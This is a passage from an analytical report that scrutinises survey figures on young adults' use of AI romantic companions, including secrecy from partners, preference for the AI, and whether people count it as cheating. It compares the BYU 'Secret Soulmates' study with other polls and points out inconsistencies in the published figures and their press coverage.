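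Chatbot logs avoid some of the problems with surveys because they don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. The 2024 brief from the Institute for Family Studies cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, after creative writing. This is evidence of real demand, and bogus survey-takers cannot distort it. But the logs can't show what share of young adults use AI this way, because one heavy user may account for hundreds of chats and a log doesn't usually reveal the user's age or marital status.

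### Whether people in relationships use AI companions more

Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano, in their essay for the Institute for Family Studies, suggest that people in relationships "may be just as likely, if not more likely" than single people to use AI companions. *Secret Soulmates* contains no figures for single people, so it cannot support this claim on its own. The best evidence is still the earlier survey, in which people in committed relationships reported more use than single people. The researchers probably questioned single people again in the new survey and then excluded them. If so, publishing those answers would make the claim easy to test.

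Surveys of single people do not fill the gap. Match (2025) and researchers from the Kinsey Institute, which studies sexuality, released a national survey of single adults in June 2025. According to Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, 16% of those singles had interacted with AI as a romantic companion. The question asked whether people had ever done this and gave companionship or emotional support as an example. The equivalent BYU figure would therefore be the doubtful 49%, not the similar 15%.

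The Independent reports that in a survey by Vantage Point, a counselling practice, 53% of respondents with an intimate or romantic AI relationship were in a committed relationship with a human. This finding has also encouraged the idea that AI lovers are mostly for people who already have partners. But 53% is the share of AI users who have partners, not the share of people with partners who use AI. If 60% of everyone in the survey had a partner, for example, people with partners would be about 25% less likely than single people to have an AI relationship, even though they made up most of the users.

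### Why the figures differ

Question wording probably explains much of the difference between the surveys' estimates. Gallup's respondents were more than twice as likely to say they had used AI as a friend (23%) as to say they saw it as a romantic partner (10%). Pew's young adults were almost three times as likely to report using AI for emotional support or advice as for companionship. Each survey asked the same people both questions, so sampling differences can't explain these gaps. If some BYU respondents counted long, affectionate talks with ChatGPT about their problems, the 15% figure could reflect honest answers to a question they understood more broadly than the researchers intended.

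The surveys also cover different time periods, but this doesn't explain the pattern well. More people will have done something in the past six months than in the past month, yet Elon's six-month figure is lower than Gallup's one-month figure. The BYU question has no time limit, so its figure may also include past use. Growth in AI use cannot explain the gap either, because the Pew and Elon surveys are the most recent of the four and have the lowest figures.

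The BYU result could be reconciled with Gallup's if partnered young adults used companions much more than single ones do. Suppose half of all young adults are in relationships and 15% of them regularly use AI companions. For the overall rate to be 10%, 5% of single people would have to do so, making partnered people three times as likely to be regular users. Even a larger difference would not reconcile the BYU result with the Elon estimate. If no single person used a companion, the overall rate would still be 7.5%, about twice what the Elon data suggest.

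The type of sample is a more likely source of inflation, because bogus respondents in opt-in panels often answer yes. Under the harsher assumptions in the previous section, removing them lowers the 15% to about 8%, close to Pew's and Gallup's figures. However, the Elon survey also used an opt-in panel and produced the lowest estimate. YouGov may have screened its respondents better, and the question format may also have helped. The Elon researchers asked people to tick any of eleven uses, with romantic chat last in the published version, and someone hurrying can easily leave a box empty. Willoughby and colleagues used a scale, where a careless respondent has to choose an answer.

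Embarrassment, by contrast, probably makes the low figures somewhat too low. In a survey of about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39, two in five said they would refuse to date someone who uses an AI companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24 (Axios, *Match Group says singles want AI help*, 2026). People who expect that reaction may not want to admit their use even in an anonymous survey, and those who hide it from a husband or wife have a further reason not to.

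But under-reporting would have to be very large to close the gap. For a true rate of 15% to appear as 7% in Pew's survey, more than half of users would have to deny it. For it to appear as 3.6% in the Elon survey, about three in four would. Embarrassment should also have affected the BYU respondents, which would put the true rate there above 15% and widen the gap. A long survey about AI companions may make the habit seem normal and so draw out more admissions than a single item in a general technology survey. That could account for a few percentage points, though no one has tested it.

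### A defensible range

The evidence suggests that between about 4% and 10% of young American adults in general have recently used AI romantically. The low figure is Elon's estimate, and the high one is Gallup's, taken at face value. Pew's 7% falls in the middle, although it measures something slightly different. Even 4% is about one young adult in 25, which supports the study's claim that the most conservative estimates still describe something worth studying.

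For young adults who are dating, engaged or married, 15% is best treated as the upper end of the range. *Secret Soulmates* is the only one of these surveys that reports a rate for this group, and people in relationships may use companions more than single people do. But its sample was young and opt-in, it left "often" undefined, and its definition could include emotional support. The other surveys all suggest a lower rate. The true rate is plausibly between 4% and 15%, and seems more likely to be below 10% than above it.

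The share who have ever tried a romantic chatbot is less certain. Two opt-in surveys with different questions put it at around a quarter of young adults. The BYU report implies 49%, which is too high to use unless a better sample confirms it. A journalist could write that 15% of partnered young adults in an opt-in survey said they often chat with an AI romantic companion, while surveys of young adults in general suggest that 4% to 10% have recently used AI this way.

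## What the figures on secrecy and on preferring the AI mean

Willoughby and colleagues asked regular users of AI romantic companions how much their human partner knew about their use. Thirty percent said their partner knew nothing, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said their partner was mostly but not fully aware. The claim that more than half of regular users hide at least part of what they do comes from adding these three figures, which total 55%.

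All of these are shares of regular users, who make up 14.9% of the sample before rounding. Multiplying by that rate gives the share of all partnered young adults:

0.149 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%, whose partner knows nothing

0.149 × 0.55 = 0.082, or about 8%, whose partner does not know everything

| What the partner knows | Share of regular users | Share of all partnered young adults | Approximate number of respondents |
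|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 4.5% | 109 |
| Somewhat aware | 11% | 1.6% | 40 |
| Mostly aware | 14% | 2.1% | 51 |
| Fully aware (the remainder) | 45% | 6.7% | 163 |

The authors do not print the 45%. It is what remains, and it could include people who skipped the question.

### How much of the 55% is hiding

"More than half" are hiding something only if we count the 14% who said their partner was "mostly aware". Suppose a woman's husband knows that she talks to an AI boyfriend most evenings but has never read the chats. She might reasonably choose "mostly aware", and few people would say she was hiding the AI boyfriend. Without that group, the figure falls to 41%. Also, 70% of regular users have a partner who knows at least something, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Willoughby and colleagues' press release that "secrecy is the norm".

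The question was also about what the partner knows, and a partner can be unaware of AI use that the user hasn't tried to hide. Some users may never have thought to mention it. The survey also relied on users' accounts of what their partners had noticed, and some users may be wrong.

The 55% represents about 200 of roughly 360 regular users. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five percentage points, so "about half" is safer than "more than half". The study uses "more than half" in its summary and "half" in the body.

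It isn't certain that the 55% describes only the people who often chat. In the body, the group consists of those who "often used AI companions or roleplayed" with them. Since 15% often chat, 13% often role-play and 9% do both, the share who do at least one is:

15% + 13% − 9% = 19%

If that is the right group, about 6% of partnered young adults have a partner who knows nothing, and about 10% have one who does not know everything. The summary seems to refer to the 15% instead, which gives lower figures of 4.5% and 8%.

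Bogus respondents could distort these figures more than they distort the 15%, because anyone who clicks "often" without reading lands in the small group of regular users. In the earlier harsh example, 80 of 150 apparent regular users were bogus. If those 80 spread their answers evenly over the four levels of awareness, 60 of them would count as not fully disclosing. The 55% figure represents about 82 of the 150, so only 22 of the 70 genuine users, a little under a third, would be not fully disclosing. If the bogus respondents mostly chose "fully aware" instead, genuine users would be more secretive than the survey suggests.

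Two further figures on disclosure are harder to interpret, and neither is reliable enough to quote. Users whose partners were partly aware estimated that the partner knew about 37% of their AI use on average, and only 28% said the partner knew about more than half of it. But out of every 100 regular users, 25 had a partly aware partner, and 14 of those 25 said "mostly aware", so the share whose partner knew about more than half should be 56%. Perhaps the 28% describes all 55 out of 100 who had not fully disclosed, since 14 out of 55 is about 25%. But then the 37% average looks too high, because more than half of those people had a partner who knew nothing.

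### Who the 69% are

In the summary, the authors write that it mattered at least somewhat to 69% of users that their partner did not find out everything about their AI use. In the body, the 69% are frequent users "who were hiding their use". This sounds like a small difference in wording, but it almost halves the figure. If "hiding" covers everyone who had not fully disclosed, then:

0.55 × 0.69 = 0.38, or 38% of regular users

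That is just under 6% of all partnered young adults, compared with about 10% if the summary is right. If "hiding" includes only the 30% whose partner knew nothing, the share falls further, to 21% of regular users.

The version in the body text is more believable. If 69% of all regular users wanted to keep the full extent from their partner, but only 55% had a partner who did not already know it, then at least 14% wanted to hide something their partner already knew. Careless answers could produce this contradiction, but the simpler explanation is that the 69% applies to a smaller group. The authors nevertheless repeated the broader version in the press release and in their essay for the Institute for Family Studies.

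### How "1 in 7" became a secret romance

In the survey, about 1 in 7 partnered young adults regularly used an AI romantic companion, but not all of them did so secretly. About 1 in 22 had a companion their partner knew nothing about, and about 1 in 12 had one their partner did not fully know about. Several news outlets merged the findings on use and secrecy. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported that 1 in 7 have a "secret and frequent romantic attachment on the side", but its next sentence said that most of them keep some aspect of it secret, which implies that some do not.

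AfroTech, a technology news site, reported that 15% were "regularly maintaining secret romantic interactions". It also attributed the 69% to "respondents", which taken literally would mean nearly 1,700 of the 2,431 people surveyed, but the body of the study implies about 137.

The institutes' own publicity probably encouraged the mistake. The press release opens with young adults "maintaining secret romantic interactions" and gives the 1 in 7 figure two sentences later, so a reporter in a hurry could easily combine the two. *Secret Soulmates AI Romantic Companions and Real Life Relationships*, the Wheatley Institute's web page for the study, opens the same way. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, put "secret romances" in the headline and first paragraph of its article on Willoughby and colleagues' study, but further down gave the correct breakdown of 30%, 11% and 14%.

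Some versions are less faithful to the data. The Institute for Family Studies lists on its site a news story whose headline states that young adults hide their full use from partners 69% of the time, which presents a share of people as a frequency. The "secret" 1 in 7 also appears in *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development hosts. A notice on the entry states that it does not represent the organisation's official views, but someone searching for evidence of AI harms may still find it before finding the study.

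### What users expect their partner to think

Half of regular users said their partner would react positively to learning about their AI companion, and another 16% expected a neutral reaction. But among those who had not fully disclosed their use, 52% agreed that their partner would disapprove. Willoughby and colleagues treat the optimistic answers as conflicting with the wish for secrecy, and suggest that young adults "often fail to see" what their AI use implies for their relationships.

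Most of the conflict between these figures disappears once it is clear which group each percentage describes. The 52% is a share of the 55%, so it amounts to 29% of regular users. Subtracting the positive and neutral answers from 100% leaves 34% who presumably expected a negative reaction, and that group could include the entire 29%. The half who expected a positive reaction could consist largely of the 45% whose partners already know everything, and who may have been describing a reaction they had already seen. The 38% who want to keep the full extent from their partner is also close to the 34%. It seems likely that many regular users are open and expect no trouble, while a smaller group hide their use because they do expect it. Publishing the two groups' answers separately would help check this.

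Of the users who had not fully disclosed their use of AI companions, 52% expected their partner to disapprove, and 34% thought that disclosing it would have a negative effect on the relationship. So at least 18% expected disapproval without expecting the relationship to suffer. These figures are the users' guesses, and the survey did not include their partners.

Only 32% of regular users called it "bad" to keep an AI companion secret from a partner. The study interprets this as users feeling justified, often because they assume their partner wouldn't care. That explanation fits the half who were optimistic about their partner's reaction better than it fits those who said it was important that their partner never find out.

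Among frequent users, 42% said keeping the secret took little or no effort. The authors conclude from this that ease is one of the main reasons people hide their use. But the ease of keeping a secret doesn't explain why someone would want to keep it. It's also unclear whether the 42% includes people whose partners know everything, for whom the question makes little sense. If it doesn't, most of those keeping a secret found that it took at least some effort.

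In their essay for the Institute for Family Studies, three of the researchers offer a more convincing motive for secrecy. Explicit or romantic messages to a chatbot read just like messages to a human lover, and may include complaints about the real partner. Willoughby told Deseret News that users feel comfortable with what they are doing but would not want a partner to read the transcript, because it would look like cheating. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and they have published no figures on why people kept their use to themselves.

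The Wheatley study also warns that "some young adult men are retreating into secret digital relationships". It reports that men use companions more than women do and are more likely to wish their partner resembled the AI, but it gives no separate secrecy figures for men and women, so it doesn't show whether men are more secretive.

### Secrecy and privacy between partners

*Secretive and close?* (Jaffé, Douneva and Albath, 2023), which reports experiments on confiding, begins by noting that people keep secrets all the time, so the 55% is hard to judge without a comparison. If a similar share of young adults had not fully told their partner about their pornography use, their spending or their messages to an ex, AI companions would look like one more private habit. Willoughby and colleagues asked about pornography use but do not report whether partners knew about it.

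Some people are also generally more secretive than others. Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen (2025), in *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy*, surveyed 220 people with an average age of 24. Those with a strong tendency to conceal personal information kept more secrets and viewed secrecy more favourably. A man who hides his AI girlfriend and sees nothing wrong with hiding her may well hide other things too, in which case the chatbot does little to explain his secrecy.

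There are still good reasons to take concealment seriously. *Secret disclosure and social relationships in groups* reviews evidence that people who keep personal secrets have to monitor what they say, which adds to their stress. Merely intending to conceal something can make the mind wander and reduce well-being. Earlier studies also found that withholding personal information lowers satisfaction, closeness and trust in a relationship. The link probably runs both ways, because people are more likely to confide in someone they already feel close to.

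This research is a reason not to assume that the 42% who found secrecy easy were untroubled by it. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which introduces a scale for measuring the burden of a secret, distinguishes the effort of holding information back from preoccupation with it. Someone may delete a chat easily and still think about it during dinner. The BYU question, as reported, covers only effort. Willoughby and colleagues also did not report relationship quality separately for users who were open and users who were not, which would have been a useful first step towards separating the effects of the secret from those of the chatbot.

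Privacy researchers ask who has a right to control which information. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on Communication Privacy Management, a theory in which each person has a boundary around what is theirs to tell, and a couple has a shared boundary around what the two of them know. Couples usually loosen their individual boundaries as they grow closer, for example by sharing passwords or devices. A user who keeps a fantasy private is protecting an individual boundary, but telling a chatbot about a girlfriend's panic attacks takes her information outside the shared boundary, whether or not she knows that the chatbot exists.

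Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people from Asia, Europe and North America who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some worried that their conversations would be exposed or that the platform was monitoring them. They protected their own and other people's identities, and kept the AI partner separate from the rest of their digital lives. A user can hide a companion from a spouse more easily than from the company that runs it. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) cites research that found extensive tracking on romantic AI services, and chatbots whose assurances about privacy contradicted the companies' formal policies.

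Shame can keep users from telling anyone, not only their partner, about the AI. Ma and colleagues found that some potential participants were ashamed or uncomfortable discussing their AI partners, even with researchers. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had an AI partner in early adulthood. They asked for chat screenshots only after the interviews, once they had built some trust, because participants might consider the chats more sensitive than their answers. Someone who has told nobody may be more worried about ridicule than about betraying a boyfriend or girlfriend.

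### Why Reddit posts show so little secrecy

A study of an online community had very different results. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts by topic and circumstances. In 4.1% of posts, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7% the writer was keeping it secret from a human partner.

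These percentages of posts amount to about 62 posts and 11 posts. Among the posts that fit one of the two descriptions, about 15% involved a secret. That is half the rate in the BYU survey, where 30% of regular users had a partner who knew nothing. There are too few posts to support much of a conclusion. A second language model repeated the sorting, and its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's. Changing a handful of labels would alter the result considerably.

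People who post there are also unusual in having chosen to write publicly about their AI partner, though under a pseudonym. Someone hiding an AI girlfriend from his wife has an obvious reason not to post. The researchers could collect only the most popular posts, and the forum welcomes favourable accounts. However, Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that pseudonyms may make people more candid than they would be in a survey.

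The study's largest group, like the BYU figures, needs careful interpretation. It consists of the 72.1% of posts whose writers were single *or did not mention a human partner*, although the researchers' overview says that 72.1% of users are single. A married woman who posts a picture of her AI boyfriend and doesn't mention her husband would be in this group. The posts therefore cannot show how many writers had human partners or how many of those partners knew about the AI companion.

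The individual accounts are more useful than the percentages. One woman wrote that her husband was not jealous and welcomed the relationship because he could see her changing for the better. Another woman's boyfriend knew about her companion, Cipher, but later told her "out of nowhere" that he was no longer comfortable with it, and she was torn between them. A single question about whether a partner is aware cannot capture that kind of change, and a user who truthfully answers "fully aware" may still end up arguing with their partner about the companion.

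### Whether users prefer the AI

The percentages on preference in the study's summary differ by 10 to 23 points from those in the body, although both describe the same questions and attribute the answers about talking and openness to people who regularly chat with a companion. Willoughby and colleagues also give separate results for men and women on some questions. The last column combines these, assuming that 49% of regular users are men, as the rates of regular chatting imply.

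| Statement | Summary | Body | Men and women combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to talk to the AI about feelings than to real people | 68% | 88% | not given by sex |
| More open with the AI than with real people | 66% | 88% | not given by sex |
| Easier to be oneself with the AI | 65% | 88% | not given by sex |
| Wish partner behaved more like the AI | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Wish conversations with partner were more like those with the AI | 56% | 68% | 64% |

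The study does not mention the discrepancies. A typing error could turn 68% into 88%, but it would not explain all five rows. The summary may describe a broader group that includes occasional users, who would presumably be less enthusiastic, or it may come from an earlier analysis that nobody updated. The summary and the table may also count different answers as agreement.

Among frequent users in the chart, 63.3% of men and 52.8% of women wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and 70.6% of men and 58.5% of women wished their conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. The overall figures must lie between those for men and women, but the summary's 50% and 56% are lower than both. The summary's figures therefore cannot be for the same people, counted in the same way, as the chart's. The body's 60% and 68% are possible, but only if men made up roughly 70% to 80%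 of frequent users, far more than the study's other figures suggest.

Until the difference is explained, it is best to quote both versions as a range: 50% to 60% of regular users, or about 7% to 9% of all partnered young adults, wished their partner behaved more like the AI. Press coverage generally used the lower figures because those are in the press release.

Yea-saying, the tendency to agree with any statement, could have inflated either version. Agreement favours the AI in every reported statement, so a respondent who agrees with everything looks like someone who prefers a chatbot. The identical 88% for three separate statements may be a sign of this, though people who find it easier to talk to an AI would also tend to be more open with it. A statement worded the other way, such as "I would rather discuss a bad day with my partner", would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

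Men and women differed most over looks. Among those who often used companions, 62.1% of men wished their partner looked more like the AI, compared with 40.3% of women. With roughly 180 people of each sex, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could more easily produce the gaps of 10 to 12 points on behaviour and conversation.

None of these statements shows that users would choose the AI over their partner. The three about talking and openness compare the AI with "real people", which includes bosses and parents as well as partners. Someone who wishes her husband were as patient as a chatbot is complaining about his patience, as many people who have never used a companion would. When the Wheatley Institute asked a more direct question in its earlier survey of adults of all ages, 21% of users said they preferred talking to an AI companion over talking to real people. The samples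 differ too much for a strict comparison, but the large gap between 21% and 88% suggests that many people who find a chatbot easier to talk to would still rather talk to a person.

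## Whether partners count it as cheating

In Willoughby and colleagues' survey, about four in ten respondents disagreed that having an AI companion alongside a human partner is cheating, 28% were neutral, and about a third said it is. When asked whether using one while married is acceptable, 37% agreed, 32% were neutral, and 31% disagreed.

The researchers asked respondents for their own views and did not interview their partners. If a wife who chats with an AI boyfriend says this isn't cheating, we don't know whether her husband agrees. The figures also combine users and non-users, though this probably makes little difference. Even if none of the 15% who often chat with a companion called it cheating, the share among everyone else would be 38% (0.32 ÷ 0.85), compared with 32% overall.

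Half of regular users expected their partner to react positively, but that may be too optimistic. In *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, Nordmo, Næss and colleagues (2020) had people read about robots built for sex or for platonic love. The results suggest that people project their own feelings about robots onto their partner, and so misjudge the partner. If the same is true of chatbots, a man who thinks his AI girlfriend is harmless will tend to assume his wife would agree.

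### Polls in Britain and the United States

The most detailed poll on this is British, a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,882 people about relationships, conducted on 9 and 10 July. *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?* reports the answers on infidelity. Respondents classed 12 behaviours as cheating, harmless, or neither. 30% classed romantic or sexual conversations with an AI chatbot as cheating, 10% as harmless, and 41% as neither.

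The four in ten in the BYU study who disagreed that it is cheating probably include people who would choose the middle answer, that an AI girlfriend is wrong but less serious than an affair. Still, 37% of the BYU sample called AI companions acceptable even in marriage, so these young Americans seem more tolerant than the British public.

In 2025 the Kinsey Institute and DatingAdvice.com asked 2,000 American singles, aged 18 to 91, what they would consider cheating by a partner. A third said that "sexting" (exchanging sexual messages) with an AI would be cheating (Mendelson, 2025, *What Infidelity Looks Like In Modern Relationships*), and 72% said the same of sexting with a human (VICE, *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI*).

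| Behaviour | Britons who call it cheating | US singles who call it cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with someone else | 94% | 84% |
| Sexual messages or pictures to another person | 82% (nude pictures) | 72% (sexting) |
| Kissing someone else | 73% | 70% |
| Engaging directly with a sexual performer online | 47% | 45% (sending money or gifts) |
| Romantic or sexual chat with an AI | 30% | about 33% (sexting) |
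| Watching pornography | not asked | about 20% |

The two polls are worded differently, but in both, people judge sexual chat with an AI more leniently than dealings with a human online performer. Among the American singles, the share who count AI sexting as cheating is about 13 points higher than for pornography and almost 40 points lower than for sexting with a person.

In the YouGov poll, women were more likely than men to call AI chat cheating (38% versus 22%). Men in the BYU survey were somewhat more likely to be regular users, so the user in a mixed-sex couple will more often be the man, who is less likely to consider it cheating.

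### How the wording changes the answer

Some outlets reported a much higher figure under headlines that made it sound low, such as LADbible's *Only half of adults would consider romantic AI relationships as cheating* and a Texas radio station's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (Scotty, 2025). The radio station's article reports that 49% considered an AI romance cheating and 33% did not. Both articles are based on Vantage Point Counseling's *Artificial Romance*, a survey of 1,012 American adults.

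Respondents could say that having an AI relationship alongside a human one is cheating and unacceptable, cheating but acceptable, or not cheating. In the sample, 49% chose the first answer and about 18% chose the second, so about two-thirds called it cheating.

The age pattern also depends on whether one or both cheating answers count. Vantage Point presented younger adults as the strictest, and 57% of those aged 18 to 29 chose "cheating and unacceptable", compared with 42% of those over 60. With both cheating answers counted, the figure is 67% for the youngest group and 71% for people aged 45 to 60. The published percentages also imply that only about 138 respondents were under 30, which would mean a margin of error of about eight points for that group even in a random sample.

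Vantage Point's figures are roughly twice the BYU study's, partly because its respondents had no neutral option. Leaving out the neutral answers in the BYU survey gives:

32 ÷ (32 + 40) = 44% who call it cheating

The rest of the gap may come from the phrase "romantic or intimate AI relationship", which sounds more serious than using a companion. The Vantage Point sample also looks unusual, since 28% of respondents claimed to have such a relationship.

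Other American polls are closer to the BYU result. In Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, 24% of adults and 36% of Generation Z said that flirting with AI is cheating. The radio station Alice 96.5 reports that in Match's 2025 survey of 5,001 people, 40% of singles said that an AI boyfriend or girlfriend counts as cheating. That figure is not in Match's announcement, so the exact wording of the question is uncertain.

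Few of these polls separate sex from feelings. The Kinsey survey did, and the answers were almost the same. Nearly a third called sexting with an AI infidelity, and 29% said so of forming a romantic connection with one. These figures can't be added to get 61%, because anyone who objected to both would be counted twice. AI Girlfriend Coach (2026), a company with a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed 1,709 adults and found that 33% considered any romantic or sexual interaction with an AI to be cheating. Another 17% said it becomes cheating once the partner grows attached.

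None of the polls compared open use with secret use, the comparison that would help most in interpreting the BYU findings. The closest is YouGov's question about secretly messaging or meeting an ex, which 69% called cheating, compared with 52% for a deep emotional attachment to someone else. Secrecy may explain part of that difference, but people also have other reasons to worry about exes. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about a partner's AI companion and the other half about one the partner had kept secret.

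### Experiments on jealousy

*Digital Lovers and Jealousy* (Prochazka and Brooks, 2024) came closer to measuring what would hurt people than polls that ask what they call cheating. Its 349 participants read short descriptions of technologies and said whether they would feel jealous or angry if their partner used them. Some descriptions were of "virtual friend" chatbots that differed in how well they could engage a user emotionally. The more emotionally capable the chatbot, the more jealousy and anger participants expected to feel, and the more they wanted it banned.

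This suggests that better conversation makes a chatbot more threatening even when nobody presents it as a lover. Attitudes may therefore change as the models improve.

Nordmo and colleagues found a different result with robots. Women in their experiment expected to feel more jealous if their partner got a sex robot than if he got a robot for platonic love. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on the theory in evolutionary psychology that women mind emotional infidelity more. The finding may not apply to AI companions, because robots have bodies and most AI companions exist only as text, voice and pictures.

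Both experiments measured how jealous people imagined they would feel, which may poorly predict how they would react if they found the messages. As described, neither experiment compared a chatbot with a human rival. The Kinsey figures on sexting are the best available evidence for that comparison, but they cover whether people call something cheating, not how they feel about it.

### Whether cheating needs another person

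Those who say it isn't cheating usually argue that no other person is involved. English law has likewise treated adultery as requiring another person, and the law firm Saracens Solicitors is clear in *AI Divorce in the UK* (2026) that an AI relationship doesn't count. But the legal definition doesn't settle what a husband or wife may reasonably resent, and the firm says spouses increasingly blame such relationships for the end of a marriage.

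A more philosophical argument against calling it cheating compares the companion to a character in a novel. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of how people feel towards their AI companions, draws on two philosophers who argue along these lines. Paula Sweeney thinks of a chatbot as both a technology and a fictional character. Fintan Mallory adds that users engage with the character through make-believe, without believing it is real. On this view, a woman who tells her AI boyfriend she loves him is playing a part, and her husband has no more reason to complain than if she had cried over a film.

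The comparison suits someone who invents a persona and keeps real life out of the story, but it works less well for a man who writes as himself, about his fiancée, to a character that replies to what he tells it. Commenters on a social media poll described in *'My Dataset of Love'* disagreed. One called dating an AI emotional infidelity because, unlike a game, it involves a "learning" process and more emotional investment. Others replied that an AI's answers can be rewritten and that it cannot offer a future. Of the 10,555 voters, 38% considered dating an AI cheating, but the voters were self-selected and do not represent any wider population.

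Willoughby and colleagues argue that exchanges with an AI can never be "genuinely relational" and advise against calling them a relationship. If they are right, that supports the view that these exchanges aren't cheating, since it is hard to be unfaithful with something one cannot have a relationship with. To criticise the practice, they need a different argument, based on what the user does to the human partner.

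Michael Salas, the therapist who ran the Vantage Point survey, says in Daily News Hungary's *Many don't see online AI affairs as cheating* that cheating also includes "secrecy, deception, and breaking agreements". Psychotherapy Networker's *The Future of Affairs* raises the problem of people diverting intimacy from their partners by spending hours a day telling a chatbot about desires and sorrows that their partners never hear. But few partners will mind someone venting to a chatbot after a stressful day or asking it for relationship advice, the psychologist Rachel Needle says in AARP's *Is a Romantic Relationship With a Chatbot Cheating?*

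### The same messages, disclosed and hidden

These arguments lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose Tom is engaged to Maya and spends 40 minutes a night messaging an AI girlfriend. Some of the messages are explicit, and some complain about Maya. In one version, Maya knows, has read many of the messages and has agreed to them. In another, the messages are the same, but Tom deletes them and tells her he is working.

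If cheating requires another person, Tom isn't cheating in either version. In the second version, he is lying, as he would be if he hid a gambling habit, and Maya can object to the lie. This view is consistent, but it makes the sexual and romantic content irrelevant, and that content is probably what would upset her most.

If cheating means breaking an agreement, the first version isn't cheating. The second is harder to judge because Tom and Maya may never have discussed chatbots. Mendelson notes that many people assume their partner defines infidelity as they do. If Tom and Maya never discussed it, he was unfaithful only if he broke an unspoken understanding. His lie about working is decent evidence that he knew Maya would have objected.

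Deceit also separates the two versions, but it is too broad to define cheating. Someone who lies to their partner about the price of a bicycle isn't being unfaithful. The deceit has to be about sex or romance, so the answer still depends on whether a chatbot can take part in either.

The argument from diverted intimacy applies almost equally to both versions, because Tom spends the same 40 minutes and confides the same things whether or not Maya knows and agrees. Anyone who relies on this argument should also object to open use. They should also explain why a best friend or a diary isn't a rival, since Tom could confide just as much in either. Diverted intimacy seems to explain better why Maya might feel lonely than why she might feel cheated on.

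Willoughby told Deseret News that users don't think they are cheating but would not want a partner to read the transcript. That remark works as a test of Tom's own view, which he passes in the first version and fails in the second. Failing shows that he expects Maya to be hurt, which is a good reason to talk to her, but it doesn't prove that he is cheating. Many faithful people would hate their partner to read their diary or their notes from therapy.

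A couple's agreement about cheating can fail to cover chatbots. Futurism's *Good Time Call* recounts a Reddit post by a woman who had been married for 14 years and wrote that she caught her husband having phone sex with a voice chatbot. Before they married, and without chatbots in mind, the couple had agreed that "emotional cheating" was acceptable as long as nothing physical happened. He had arguably kept to that agreement, but she wrote that it "felt like a knife went through me". The post was anonymous and its author has since deleted it, so it may be invented. Commenting on it in IBTimes UK's *Is A Sexual Relationship With AI Considered Cheating?*, the therapist Marisa Cohen said that whether it counts as cheating depends on how a couple understands its boundaries.

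### Couples who use AI companions openly

Fike (2026), in *Meet 'AI-Poly,' the Dating Trend*, describes couples who have adopted the first version of Tom and Maya's arrangement and welcome AI companions into their relationship. The name comes from polyamory, in which people have more than one romantic relationship with everyone's consent. InsideHook's *Yes, AI Relationships Count As Cheating* also judges AI relationships by consent and honesty, and notes that some people credit an AI companion with saving their human relationship.

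Nobody has a good estimate of how many people accept a partner's use of an AI companion. About 45% of regular users in the BYU survey apparently had a partner who was fully aware of their use, but some of those partners may have been unhappy about it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, asked whether the real-life partner knew and then whether they could accept it. A survey that asked both questions would show how many of the partners who know about the use agree to it and how many are only resigned to it.

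Couples who are open about AI companion use report mostly favourable experiences, but these accounts come largely from people who chose to tell their story. Even so, the Reddit posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected include a boyfriend who changed his mind as well as a husband who approved. In the BYU survey, 68% of partnered people who used AI companions believed the companions enhanced their real-life relationship. Willoughby and colleagues did not report whether users with fully informed partners were more likely to believe this.

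Single people may find such an arrangement hard to negotiate from the start. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance Is Still Off Limits* reports that in the company's 2026 survey of singles aged 18 to 39, negative feelings about dating an AI outweighed positive ones by about four to one. Dating an AI was the only use of AI in the survey that singles rejected outright.

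## How the link with relationship quality was calculated

Willoughby and colleagues compared heavy users of AI romantic companions with everyone else on relationship stability, communication with their partner, and satisfaction. Heavy users scored lower on stability and communication but higher on satisfaction. The most widely repeated figure, a 46% lower "likelihood" of a stable relationship, is a reduction in odds, and the corresponding reduction in probability is smaller.

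### The two groups

Heavy users were people who said they often chat with an AI romantic companion and also often role-play romantically or sexually with one. They made up 9% of the sample, or about 219 people. The results on relationship quality therefore don't describe the full 15% who often chat, because those who don't also role-play often weren't counted as heavy users.

The authors say they compared these people with those who "occasionally, infrequently, or never" used companions. That leaves about 10% of the sample unaccounted for, because 6% often chat without often role-playing and 4% do the reverse. They are probably in the comparison group. If so, about 44% of that group had chatted with a companion at some point:

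(49% − 9%) ÷ 91% = 44%

In the authors' chart of the results, this group nevertheless appears as "No AI Use".

Including lighter users in the comparison group could hide part of the difference. If relationships are steadily less stable the more people use companions, the gap between heavy users and people who have never tried one would be wider than the published gap. But the pattern may not be steady, since occasional users might be no different from people who never use companions. The authors had answers on a four-point scale and could have reported stability at each point.

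### What the scales ask

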